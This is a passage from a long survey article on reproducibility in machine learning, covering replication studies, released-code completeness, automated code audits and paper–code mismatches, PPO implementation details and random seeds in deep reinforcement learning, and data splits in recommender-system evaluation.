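Replication failed for half of the 22 papers, so papers with a problem unrelated to the outcome should also fail about 50% of the time. The failure rate for papers with ambiguous implementation, the most common problem, is close to that. Gundersen and colleagues point out that the effect of an ambiguity depends on which piece of information is missing, which they did not record. More than a third of the problems they met were ambiguities of some kind, so much of their record is little help in identifying which details matter.

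Wrong dataset versions and undescribed splits occurred only in papers that failed to replicate, and unspecified seeds occurred only in papers that replicated. From these and similar figures, Gundersen and colleagues conclude that poor data documentation is the most important source of failure and that poor code documentation hardly matters.

The seed result shows why this reading is premature. It is statistically as strong as the result on splits, since each rests on four papers that all had the same outcome, which would happen about 4.5% of the time by chance. All four papers with a missing seed were replicated, yet nobody thinks that leaving out the seed helps a replication. A much more likely explanation is that the team could notice a missing seed only by looking at the code. Code was available for seven papers, and six of those were replicated. Four papers picked at random from those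 seven would all be successes 43% of the time.

The same applies to the other code problems. Excluding compiled code, the team recorded 16 cases of problems in code, 15 of them in papers that replicated. One would expect about this result if the problems had no effect, but also if they did some harm and having the code outweighed it. Separating these explanations would require a good number of papers with clean code and as many with messy code, but the study has only seven papers with code in total.

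The results on data may have the opposite bias. A reader with the code can usually look up a split that the text does not describe, so undescribed splits are mainly a problem for papers without code. Ten of those 15 papers failed. If all four papers with undescribed splits were among those 15, all four would fail by chance 15% of the time, and the five failures with mismatched datasets would occur by chance 8% of the time. The dataset problem is still worth taking seriously because careful programming cannot recover the original numbers from different data. That argument comes from knowing how the experiments work, and these 22 papers add only a little evidence for it.

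Gundersen and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict success or failure from all 20 problem types at once. The model classified about 20 of the 22 papers correctly, and its largest weights were on the dataset version, the seeds and the split. These weights shouldn't count as separate evidence, because the team held out no papers to test the model on, and a model with 20 inputs can fit 22 papers well even when most of the inputs are noise.

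### Squaring this with Raff's results

The two studies appear to disagree about hyperparameters. Raff succeeded almost twice as often when a paper specified them. Gundersen and colleagues replicated four of the six papers with missing hyperparameters and seven of the other 16. They were surprised that sharing hyperparameters was not associated with success.

Six papers are too few to contradict Raff. A 95% interval for four successes in six runs from about 30% to 90%, which includes his 38% for papers without them. The tasks were also different, since Raff had no script in which to look up a missing learning rate. (How many of the six papers came with code is not reported.)

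Time limits may also have played a part. A badly guessed hyperparameter usually becomes apparent only when the program runs and produces the wrong results. Raff worked on some papers for years and had plenty of time to reach that stage, whereas a 40-hour limit stopped many of Gundersen and colleagues' attempts while they were still building or running the experiments. Gundersen and colleagues also needed only one matching experiment for a partial success, a looser standard than Raff's, and a poor setting may spoil some experiments but not others. Missing hyperparameters therefore seem to be a real obstacle to an independent reproduction and a much smaller one to a rerun.

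The two results on released code do not really conflict, because Gundersen's team used the code and Raff did not. Together, they suggest that most of the benefit comes from having the code to run. If papers with code replicated well mainly because careful authors both share code and write good papers, Raff should also have found a large gap between papers with and without code, but his gap was small and uncertain. The comparison is loose, since Raff's papers were mostly about methods that suited his own software library and the other team's ranged across AI.

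### How complete released code is

Code can make up for gaps in the text only if it is released and covers the experiments. *Position* reports an automated search for code in 55,377 papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. A language model picked the link most likely to lead to each paper's code, and a program then tried to download it. In 2025, the share of papers with some training or test code ranged from 41% at ICCV, a computer vision conference, to 53% at ICLR.

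The counts in *Position* better support the conclusion that code sharing has stopped rising than the paper's claim of a marked decline at all five conferences in 2025. The share of papers with code fell markedly only at ICCV, where it had been 48% in 2023. It fell by about two points at CVPR and NeurIPS and barely changed at ICLR and ICML.

For NeurIPS 2025, the model found a likely code link in 5,066 papers. The program could not download code from 2,067 of these links, and another 391 led to repositories with no training or test code, some of which held little more than a short introductory file. *Position* adds that even working repositories may lack the steps that produced a paper's best result, such as combining the outputs of several trained networks.

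A closer study of the same conference found higher code availability but lower completeness. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent, AuditOwl, to compare the claims in a random sample of 100 empirical papers with the papers' code. They retrieved code for 87 of the 100, compared with 49% in the automated search. Leaving out theoretical papers explains only a small part of the difference, since about nine in ten papers at such conferences contain experiments. The rest probably comes from differences in how the teams searched and handled failed links.

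AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium in severity. Most concerned incomplete code or a mismatch between what the paper describes and what the code does. In just 8% of the papers, the agent found code that produces every result it tried to trace. The system tried to refute each finding in a second pass before listing it. Eleven machine learning researchers then checked 120 of the findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial.

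Most of the 609 discrepancies are real, but AuditOwl found them by reading code and running small checks, not by attempting full replications. A paper with seven discrepancies might still replicate without much trouble. The human check covered only the problems AuditOwl reported, so the number it missed is unknown.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a pre-publication audit of all 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. For each table and figure, the paper's authors stated which command produces it, how long the command takes to run, how closely the numbers should match and which parts outsiders could not reproduce. AI agents then spent up to 30 minutes checking each of the 133 results.

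The agents obtained fresh output for only 48 of the 133 cases. In 68 of the other 85, they saw no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because the authors had already said that the data were private or that the full run would take too long. Human reviewers eventually raised 20 issues across ten papers, including missing implementations and code that did not match the paper. The organisers would not publish a paper until its issues were resolved, which gave the authors a strong reason to respond. All 20 issues were closed after corrections, explanations or extra files, though in some cases full reproduction remained unconfirmed.

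Dong and colleagues then repeated the audit of those ten papers with the authors' statements blanked out. Over three repetitions, the agents asked for action on 84 of 117 results, compared with 68 when they could read the statements. Some apparent faults in the paper or code are therefore just details that the authors know but haven't written down. In one case, a reviewer asked which configuration and label files belonged to a demonstration. The author answered within six hours, and the reviewer could then run the demonstration. Such replies would explain why authors' answers seemed to help Raff so much.

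Even complete code for a new method may also not be enough to test a paper's main claim. If a paper claims that its method beats five older ones, a replicator needs the code for all six and needs to know how thoroughly the authors tuned the older methods. Researchers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, have made this point most forcefully. Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues (2025), in *We share our code online*, argue that code for the proposed model alone is usually not sufficient. According to *ACM TORS Raises the Bar* (2026), a journal in that field has adopted a policy that emphasises the whole experiment, including the older methods and their tuning. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) examined one group of papers from a leading conference and could not confirm most of their claims, in part because the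 released code and data often did not match the descriptions.

### Where paper and code disagree

Most machine learning code is on GitHub, a website where users can publicly report problems, known as issues. People who get stuck with a repository often report it there, so the site is a large record of obstacles to reruns. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 such reports on 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, using a language model to pick out the ones about reproducibility. They sorted the reports by whether the program crashed and how far it got.

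| Type of failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediate crash | The program fails at the start, for example because a module is missing |
| Late crash | The program fails during training or evaluation |
| Silent wrong set-up | The settings, data, trained weights or evaluation differ from what the paper intends, though each script may run |
| Silent wrong number | The program finishes, but its result disagrees with the paper |

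The silent wrong set-up was the most common type at every conference, accounting for 52% to 59% of the reports. Unlike a crash, it gives no immediate sign that something is wrong. The user may spend days on training before suspecting a problem, and can recognise it only by comparing the code with the paper.

The text remains useful even when the code is available. Li and colleagues tested this with an AI agent that searched for the reported problems without running any code. The agent pinpointed at least one reported problem for 51% of the ICLR 2026 papers when it had only the repository, and for 60% when it also had the paper.

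The reports are a biased sample of obstacles. They cover fewer than one in ten of the papers accepted at those conferences, because Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one relevant report, and popular repositories attract more reports. A user may report one problem and give up before reaching the next, or fix a problem without reporting it. Some reports result from user error. In a set of 89 papers with one report each, Li and colleagues manually checked the agent's top finding whenever it matched no report, and found concrete evidence of a plausible problem every time. The most common problems were documentation that did not match the repository, missing or poorly specified files, and incomplete lists of required software.

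Comparing GitHub issues with replication reports also reveals a kind of omission that the issues miss. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 confirmed mismatches between papers and code, 42 from GitHub issues and 50 from published replications, including those of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. It excludes ordinary bugs, trivial programming details and default settings that a user can easily change, so it has little bearing on hyperparameters. In one example, a paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both quantities into the range 0 to 1.

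The mismatches between paper and code fell into three types. In 55% of cases, the code did something different from what the paper describes. In the rest, either the code lacked a step the paper describes or the paper lacked an important component the code contains. About a quarter of the mismatches concerned the core algorithm and another quarter the loss function.

Components missing from the paper made up half of the mismatches from replication reports but only about a tenth of those from GitHub. This makes sense because anyone running the authors' program gets the undocumented component automatically and has no reason to complain about it. Someone who studies the method closely enough to write a replication report is far more likely to notice. Accidental omissions from the text are therefore harder to see when there is code to run, and a record drawn mainly from users of the code will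 make them look rarer than they are.

Details that appear in the code but not in the paper are also hard for machines to spot. The best of the 22 language models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, both since superseded) found 46.7% of the 92 mismatches between paper and code, and the models generally did worst on components missing from the paper. A checker can take each step described in a paper and look for it in the code. To find what the paper left out, it has to decide which of a program's thousands of lines were important enough to mention, and authors face much the same decision when they write the paper.

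The 92 mismatches were also far from a full count. Baumgärtner and Gurevych had three models search 20 of the papers and checked the results by hand, which brought the total for those papers to 129, or more than six each. That is close to AuditOwl's median of seven, though the two projects define a discrepancy differently.

### Does releasing code weaken the text?

Raff has argued that code can do harm. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) assume that a result that can be rerun but not independently reproduced is at best ineffective science, because nobody really knows why the method works. They value open code but object to conferences treating it as the solution, and they oppose making it compulsory.

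Raff and Farris argue that releasing code creates a moral hazard because it removes the pressure on authors to describe their methods properly. Without code, other researchers can use a method only by rebuilding it from the text. Methods that can't be rebuilt fall out of use, so authors who want their work adopted have to describe it clearly. When code is available, authors can leave awkward details to the program, and a reviewer who runs it and gets the right number may not check whether it does what the paper describes. Raff and Farris reject the reply that anyone can read the code, citing research that people process code differently from prose and find it harder to understand.

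Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Its authors released the code, and researchers studied and translated it for years, but nobody publicly documented until 2019 that the paper and the code perform different steps. Raff and Farris know of no independent reproduction of the original paper. They suggest that without the code, repeated failures would have forced the authors to correct their description much sooner. They add that attempts to reproduce a follow-up paper, which extended the method to whole paragraphs, have also failed, even when one of its own authors tried. Gundersen and colleagues included that follow-up among their 22 papers, as one of the 15 without code, and had no result after 40 hours.

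Released code shows which settings were used, but readers still depend on the text to learn why. Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training, is simple enough that many people have reproduced it. But neither the paper nor the code explains how its authors chose the default settings, and other researchers later obtained large improvements by changing one of them and correcting a related formula.

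The word2vec case can also be read as an argument for releasing code. Because the code was public, someone could compare it with the paper and find the mismatch. Without the code, researchers would have known only that their own versions did not work, and they might have blamed themselves or abandoned a method that turned out to be extremely useful. The follow-up paper had no released code, and this does not seem to have led to a better description.

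Raff's own data don't support the argument either. If releasing code made authors careless about the text, papers with code should have been harder to reproduce from the text alone, and they were not. But authors who release code may be more careful to begin with, which could hide a harmful effect. Raff and Farris admit that they have no good evidence for the counterfactual and aren't sure how to design an experiment to get it. One possibility would be to check whether the text of a conference's papers became less complete after the conference made code compulsory.

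Their argument does hold for a narrower claim, that code lets people use a method without noticing what the paper leaves out. The contrast between GitHub issues and replication reports in *SciCoQA* fits this claim well. But it does not follow that the paper would have been better without the code.

Gundersen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite policy conclusion to Raff and Farris. They want conferences to expect code and data by default, to ask for a justification when authors withhold either, and possibly to reject papers that give poor reasons. *Position* considers compulsory code unrealistic, partly because companies may withhold it for legal, security or commercial reasons, and proposes a less demanding check. Authors would submit their training logs, the model's outputs and the evaluation code, and a reviewer would recompute the score. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers,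 this took about five minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a longer one. The check would catch errors in calculating or copying a score without requiring authors to release the training code. It would not detect forged outputs or help a reader rebuild the method.

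## Which unreported details change results in deep reinforcement learning?

Researchers have directly tested individual details in deep reinforcement learning by changing one or a few choices in a working program and measuring the effect on its score.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its *policy*, the rule that chooses its actions, to earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. Many experiments use the physics program MuJoCo to simulate robots such as HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg. The score is the *return*, the total reward over one attempt.

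Results in deep reinforcement learning are unusually sensitive to small details because the agent generates its own training data. An image classifier trains on the same photographs however badly it starts, but a simulated robot that starts badly may spend its first thousands of steps falling over. Its next policy then learns mostly from those falls and collects the data for the policy after it. A slightly different setting or starting weight changes the first few actions, and the difference can grow over a million or more steps.

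### The same algorithm with different scores

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) published the best-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran public implementations of four algorithms, usually changing one setting at a time, and trained five agents with different seeds for each configuration.

Network size had the most striking effect. PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah when its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. On Hopper, the same change cut its score from 2,790 to 61. TRPO, a related algorithm, scored between 2,800 and 2,950 on Hopper with either network. Both sizes were common in published papers.

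The larger network might have done better with a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on updates, because by one measure each PPO update changed the policy about 34 times as much as it did with the smaller network. A replicator who knows the learning rate but guesses the network size wrong could fail completely with one algorithm and not notice the mistake with another.

Reward scaling, which means multiplying every reward by the same number before training, also affected results. It doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, so authors could easily think it too minor to mention. Scaling factors below 0.01 prevented DDPG, another standard algorithm, from learning the HalfCheetah robot task. The effect varied between tasks.

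Henderson and colleagues also compared three public versions of TRPO with nearly the same settings.

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code (2015) | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab (2016) | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 205 | 2,828 |

OpenAI's version had the lowest score on HalfCheetah and the highest on Hopper. The programs differed in details such as how they trained the network that predicts future reward. Henderson and colleagues point out that publications often don't mention such differences, and recommend that authors report every implementation detail and release their code.

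A later, larger study confirmed that the codebase affects results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, used five popular software libraries to train PPO agents on 56 Atari games, with five agents for each library and game and the same hyperparameters throughout. Half of the agents trained with three of the libraries beat the score of a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with the other two, which Hundal and colleagues attributed to critical bugs.

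The three better libraries still differed significantly in nine games, although about three such differences would arise by chance in 56 tests. A default setting caused the difference in three of the nine games. Two libraries ended each game after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while OpenAI's allowed longer games. On Atlantis, agents trained with OpenAI's code averaged about 2.1 million points, compared with about 0.9 million for each of the others. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in OpenAI's code, its average fell to 0.85 million. On Chopper Command, OpenAI's code still scored about 900 points, against 5,500 and 6,100 for the others, and Hundal and colleagues did not find out why.

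Differences between implementations of the same algorithm can change a study's conclusions. When Hundal and colleagues used code from a different library to repeat three published experiments on the best settings for DDPG, two of the three findings changed. They also identified 23 papers that had treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable.

### How seeds can imitate a better algorithm

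Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed clearly, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. If the curves had been presented as an old method and a new one, most readers would have accepted that the new method was better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all seeds produce an agent that runs well and scores 4,000, and the other half produce one that gets stuck at 1,500. The true average is 2,750. A group of five runs with four good ones averages 3,500, while a group with only one averages 2,000. Two groups of five will differ by at least three good runs, and so by at least 1,500 points, about 11% of the time. A researcher who compares nine modifications that have no effect with the original algorithm, using fresh runs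 each time, should expect about one gap that large.

The reported p-value of 0.0016 makes the split look rarer than it can be. It suggests a chance of 1 in 625, but ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a random division would produce even the most lopsided split with a chance of at least 1 in 126. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead and that a standard test may not give enough warning, but a single split can't show how often this happens.

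Reporting the exact random seed is a separate issue from running enough seeds to know the typical result. The exact seed helps only in a rerun meant to regenerate the same numbers, and even then it may not be enough, because rounding and other sources of randomness remain. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources one at a time. The exact seed is useless in an independent reproduction, because a program written by someone else uses its random numbers in a different order, so the same seed leads to a different run.

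If a method works only with the authors' random seed, the paper's claim about it is wrong, and rerunning it with that seed would hide the problem. Missing seeds did not prevent any of Gundersen and colleagues' replications.

The number of seeds matters much more, because it determines whether the result is stable enough to replicate. In the invented example, the average of five runs typically misses the true value by about 560 points, and halving that error would take 20 runs. Henderson and colleagues surveyed seven earlier papers, which mostly used three to five runs, and two reported only their best few. A replicator who runs a method five times and scores lower than a paper's best two runs may have made no mistake.

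*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) treated the number of seeds as a question of statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size. No single number is enough for every experiment. With five runs each, Henderson and colleagues obtained a 95% interval of 1,920 to 4,165 for PPO on HalfCheetah, but a much narrower one of 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO on Hopper.

### What the PPO paper left to the code

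PPO is the most thoroughly studied case of a gap between a paper and its code. Its policy network chooses actions, and its value network predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. If an action turns out better than predicted, its *advantage* is positive and training makes the action more likely.

A large update can ruin the policy, and the ruined policy then collects useless data. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, prevents this with an explicit but computationally expensive limit on how far the policy can move. PPO uses a simpler method called clipping:

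ratio = new probability of the action ÷ old probability of the action

objective = min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function keeps the ratio within the stated range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the agent took an action that had a 10% probability and turned out well. The objective rises with the action's probability until that probability reaches 12%, after which raising it further does not increase the objective.

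In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine code-level details in OpenAI's program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. They then tested the common view among researchers that clipping explained PPO's higher scores by training PPO and TRPO with and without such details. Each average in the table is based on at least 80 agents.

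| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the details and TRPO without them. In that comparison, PPO scores 501 points higher on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and 470 points higher on Hopper. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO scores 56 points lower than TRPO on Walker2d and 99 points higher on Hopper. Someone who implemented only PPO's core algorithm would therefore find little or no improvement over TRPO on these tasks, and might reasonably conclude that the original result was false.

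In Engstrom and colleagues' tests on Humanoid, a simulated human body, PPO leads TRPO by 88 points without the details, and TRPO leads by 224 with them. The 95% intervals do not overlap in either case. These results don't support the researchers' further claim that the choice between PPO and TRPO does not seem to matter significantly once both have the same details. TRPO's lead may partly reflect tuning, because they searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO.

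They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of details to use without it. This version scored 13% lower than standard PPO on Walker2d, 6% lower on Hopper and slightly higher on Humanoid. Clipping also failed to keep the ratio within its intended range. Each round of updates starts with the new policy equal to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step can carry the policy well past the limit, depending on the learning rate and other optimizer details.

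### Which details mattered

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test every combination of only four of the nine details. In a larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots.

They grouped related choices and randomised one group at a time, keeping the rest at values known to work. They avoided changing one choice at a time because choices interact, as network size and learning rate probably did for Henderson and colleagues. Randomising everything at once did not work because almost any random combination contains at least one setting that prevents learning.

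The table compares the two studies' findings on seven details. A dash means the study did not report a separate test of that detail.

| Code-level detail | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising observations | — | Crucial on four of five robots |
| Initial weights of the networks | Needed for the best scores | Small weights in the policy's last layer raised Humanoid's score by 66% |
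| Scaling rewards | Needed for the best scores | — |
| Lowering the learning rate during training | Needed for the best scores | Very small gains, except 15% on Ant, a four-legged robot |
| Limiting the size of gradients | — | Small gain |
| Clipping the value network's updates | No evidence of benefit | Harmful |
| Epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimizer | — | No difference |

Most of the details Andrychowicz and colleagues tested had small effects, but a few had very large ones. A replicator can't tell from a paper which details have the large effects. Even Andrychowicz's team was surprised by how much the policy's initial weights mattered, a detail they say publications rarely mention.

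Their results also limit what we can conclude from the comparison of PPO with TRPO. They tested PPO's objective against five others, not including TRPO's, and PPO's performed best on four of the five robots. Code-level details can explain much of PPO's lead over TRPO, a similar algorithm, but the published algorithm still matters when the alternative is a simpler method that doesn't limit updates.

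### How four of the details work

**Normalising observations.** A simulated robot's sensors report on very different scales, such as joint angles of about 1 and speeds of about 10. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each sensor, subtracts the mean from every reading and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, the sensors with the largest readings dominate the network's early learning. The statistics come from the agent's own experience, so they are part of what it has learned, and the trained agent will not work properly if the network is saved without them.

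**Scaling rewards.** OpenAI's code doesn't multiply rewards by a fixed number. It keeps a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

total at step *t* = γ × total at step *t* − 1 + reward at step *t*

Here γ is the discount factor, typically 0.99. The program divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the totals so far. If the standard deviation is 50, a reward of 10 becomes 0.2. The program does not subtract the mean, but a replicator who read only that rewards were "normalised" might well do so. If a robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed upright, subtracting the mean would turn every reward into 0 and remove the incentive to stay up.

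**Initial weights.** The code makes the starting weights in the policy network's last layer about 100 times smaller than those in the value network's last layer. The untrained policy's average action is then close to zero whatever the robot observes, so its first movements are small and random. With larger weights, the untrained network produces large, arbitrary average actions, so the robot may throw itself in some direction before it has learned anything, and those movements become the first training data.

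The PPO paper describes training the value network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and a target. The code also clips these updates, limiting how far each prediction can usefully move in one round, similar to the limit on the policy. If the old prediction is 3, the target is 5 and the limit is 0.2, moving the prediction past 3.2 no longer reduces the loss. That limit is fairly loose when rewards are scaled so that targets are around 1, but if targets are in the thousands, the value network can hardly learn. A replicator who included clipping but missed reward scaling could therefore get worse results than one who missed both.

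### Thirty-seven details and three official versions

In *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), Huang and colleagues tried to match OpenAI's program exactly rather than test which details help. They list 13 details that apply everywhere, nine for Atari games, nine for robots and six for special network or action types. Their basic program has 322 lines. Adding the Atari details took about 40 lines of changes and the robot details about 25, so a replicator missing very little code could still get the wrong score.

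Some of the details would be hard to guess. The code sets Adam's epsilon to 0.00001, which the paper doesn't mention and users can't configure. It presses the "fire" button at the start of certain Atari games, and according to the ICLR Blog Track post, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seems to know where that practice came from. By default, the code runs as many parallel copies of the game as the user's computer has processors. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that increasing the number of copies sharply reduced performance on some robots, so the same program could give different results on different machines. The code also mishandles games that stop because of a time limit, and Huang and colleagues copied this flaw so that their version would match the original.

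OpenAI's official PPO code also has several versions. On the Atari game Breakout, the 2017 PPO paper reports a score of 274.8, OpenAI's documentation for a 2018 revision gives 114.3, and Huang and colleagues measured 409.3 with the final version from 2020. These figures come from separate tests, but independent libraries that closely follow the final version also score about 400. A paper that says only that it used OpenAI's PPO code therefore omits the version, which is an important detail.

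Papers on other algorithms also leave details to the code. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) noted this in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* after reproducing DQN, an earlier method for playing Atari games. Hundal and colleagues later compared five versions of DQN and found that one library starts reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, while another waits until much later. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives "the implementation is part of the algorithm" as the main lesson of the PPO studies.

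### Where eight months went

Ablations start from a working program, whereas a replicator has to find out why a program doesn't work. Matthew Rahtz described that experience in 2018 in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He reproduced a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind in which people compare pairs of short video clips, one network learns to predict their preferences, and an agent then trains on the predicted rewards. He planned to spend three months on it as a side project, but it took about eight.

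Some of the extra time went to things unrelated to machine learning, and the rest went to debugging. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

The worst bug delayed him by about two months. He had normalised the observations used to train the agent but forgotten to normalise those used to train the network that predicts preferences. The program didn't crash, and the prediction network's accuracy looked fine. He got a clue when he fed the network the difference between successive video frames and the results improved far more than he expected. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the fixed background, which led him to look at the scale of the inputs.

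He also found that he had implemented dropout, a standard technique, slightly wrongly, and that correcting it stopped the agent from learning altogether. The good results had depended on the mistake, so they were not evidence that each part of the program was right.

Slow feedback made every bug take longer to fix. Training an agent to win reliably at the video game Pong took about ten hours, so Rahtz could test roughly one idea a day. OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* advises that a debugging run should ideally take less than five minutes. Rahtz made faster progress once he ran fewer experiments and spent longer thinking about each one, sometimes several days.

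Randomness then made the experiments hard to interpret. Near the end, Rahtz reran three copies of a job that had succeeded on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one worked. If correct settings succeed one time in three, a single test of a correct program fails two times in three, and three tests all fail about 30% of the time. He had to repeat every run with several seeds, which contributed to a cloud computing bill of about $850.

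Most of his lost time came from his own mistakes, so his account is weak evidence that the paper omitted too much. But he warns about settings hidden in the software. In one family of Atari environments, the agent's previous action is repeated 25% of the time in place of the one it chose. Many versions also show the agent only every fourth frame. If a paper names only the game, readers have to guess which version it used.

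The account also helps explain why small omissions can cause long delays. A wrong guess about an unstated setting looks like a bug, because in both cases the agent fails to learn. If a paper leaves four yes-or-no choices unstated, there are 16 combinations to test. Testing each with three seeds at ten hours a run would take 480 hours, or 20 days on one machine. Even then, the search works only if the rest of the program is correct, which the replicator doesn't yet know.

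### Reinforcement learning for language models

Code-level details also matter when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) examined OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from human preferences and identified important details that people often overlook. The developers of DAPO, a 2025 training method, had no such code and worked from reports that withheld such details.

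*Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a typical way of distributing large reinforcement learning runs can fail to reproduce results even when the hyperparameters are the same. In these systems, some processes collect experience while another updates the network. Hardware speed can affect how out of date the policy is when it collects the data, an effect that hyperparameter lists do not capture.

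Recent evidence on seeds is more reassuring, at least for one large model. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three training runs for each of two methods of training a 35-billion-parameter model to do machine learning development tasks. The new method succeeded on 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% of tasks similar to those in training, and the simpler one on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. On less familiar tasks, the averages were 48% and 43%. The standard deviation between runs was at most one percentage point, so seeds probably don't explain either gap.

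The results may have been stable partly because all the runs started from the same model, which had already learned the basics from examples. Its early attempts were probably much more useful than those of an untrained robot, and training lasted only 100 updates. The seeds changed the order of the tasks and the model's random choices, but not its starting weights, which did vary in the experiments by Henderson and colleagues. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the measured value is 1 point, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 6.

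Errors can still compound when a language model takes many steps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports testing five finished models with ten seeds each. Scores barely changed on single-step tasks but varied by up to about 3% on multi-turn conversations. This variation comes from testing rather than training, but it is large enough to hide a small improvement.

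Some researchers still report single runs. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (November 2026), a study of language-model agents with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, bases each of its original main results on one training run with seed 0, though some additional experiments used two seeds. The paper reports this, so a replicator knows which seed to use. But one run does not show how much the score would change with another seed, and even seed 0 may not reproduce the same numbers, because the authors do not claim that their distributed software behaves identically each time.

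## What goes wrong when data preparation or evaluation code is missing?

When a replicator misses a code-level detail in reinforcement learning, the agent usually trains badly. When details of data preparation or evaluation are missing, however, a replicator may implement the method exactly as in the original study and still get a different result, because their data defines a different task or their evaluation code scores the answers differently.

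### Splits, filters and dataset versions

In recommender systems research, data preparation defines the task. These systems learn from records of what people watched or bought. To test one, researchers hide some of the records, train the system on the rest and count how many of the hidden items it suggests. The score depends on which records they hide, because hiding a random fifth is a different test from hiding each user's latest purchase. It also depends on which users they keep, because dropping those with very few records removes the hardest cases.

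*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 papers from four leading conferences that proposed deep learning methods for top-n recommendation. If a paper's code or data was not public, the researchers wrote to its authors and waited 30 days. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available, along with the original train-test split or enough information to recreate it. Seven of the 18 papers (39%) met these criteria.

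These were reruns, so the 39% measures how many papers came with usable code and data. A good programmer might have rebuilt some of the other 11 from the text. The failures also include papers that used a company's private data, which better documentation would not have fixed. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that authors often shared the code for the new algorithm but not the code for preparing the data, tuning the settings, running the older methods or computing the scores.

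The SpectralCF paper, one of the seven, shows how much a split can matter. It describes dividing the data at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and its split of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, was published. On that split, SpectralCF's recall (the share of hidden films that made it into a user's top 20) was 50% higher than that of the best simple method. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, as the paper described, SpectralCF's recall was 0.184, against 0.291 for the best simple method and 0.185 for recommending the same most popular films to everyone.

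The published test set did not look random, because its ratings were concentrated on far fewer films than a random split would produce. Popularity alone can't explain SpectralCF's advantage on that split, since the list of popular films also scored lower. The authors gave no explanation when asked. Rerunning the published files would have confirmed a claim that an independent reproduction following the text would have contradicted.

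Datasets with the same name can also have different contents. Researchers often test English-to-German translation on the test set from WMT'14, a 2014 competition. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) reports that this test set has two versions. The organisers removed about a tenth of the sentences after finding problems during the competition, which left 2,737, and later released a corrected set of 3,004. Many researchers don't know this and don't say which version they used.

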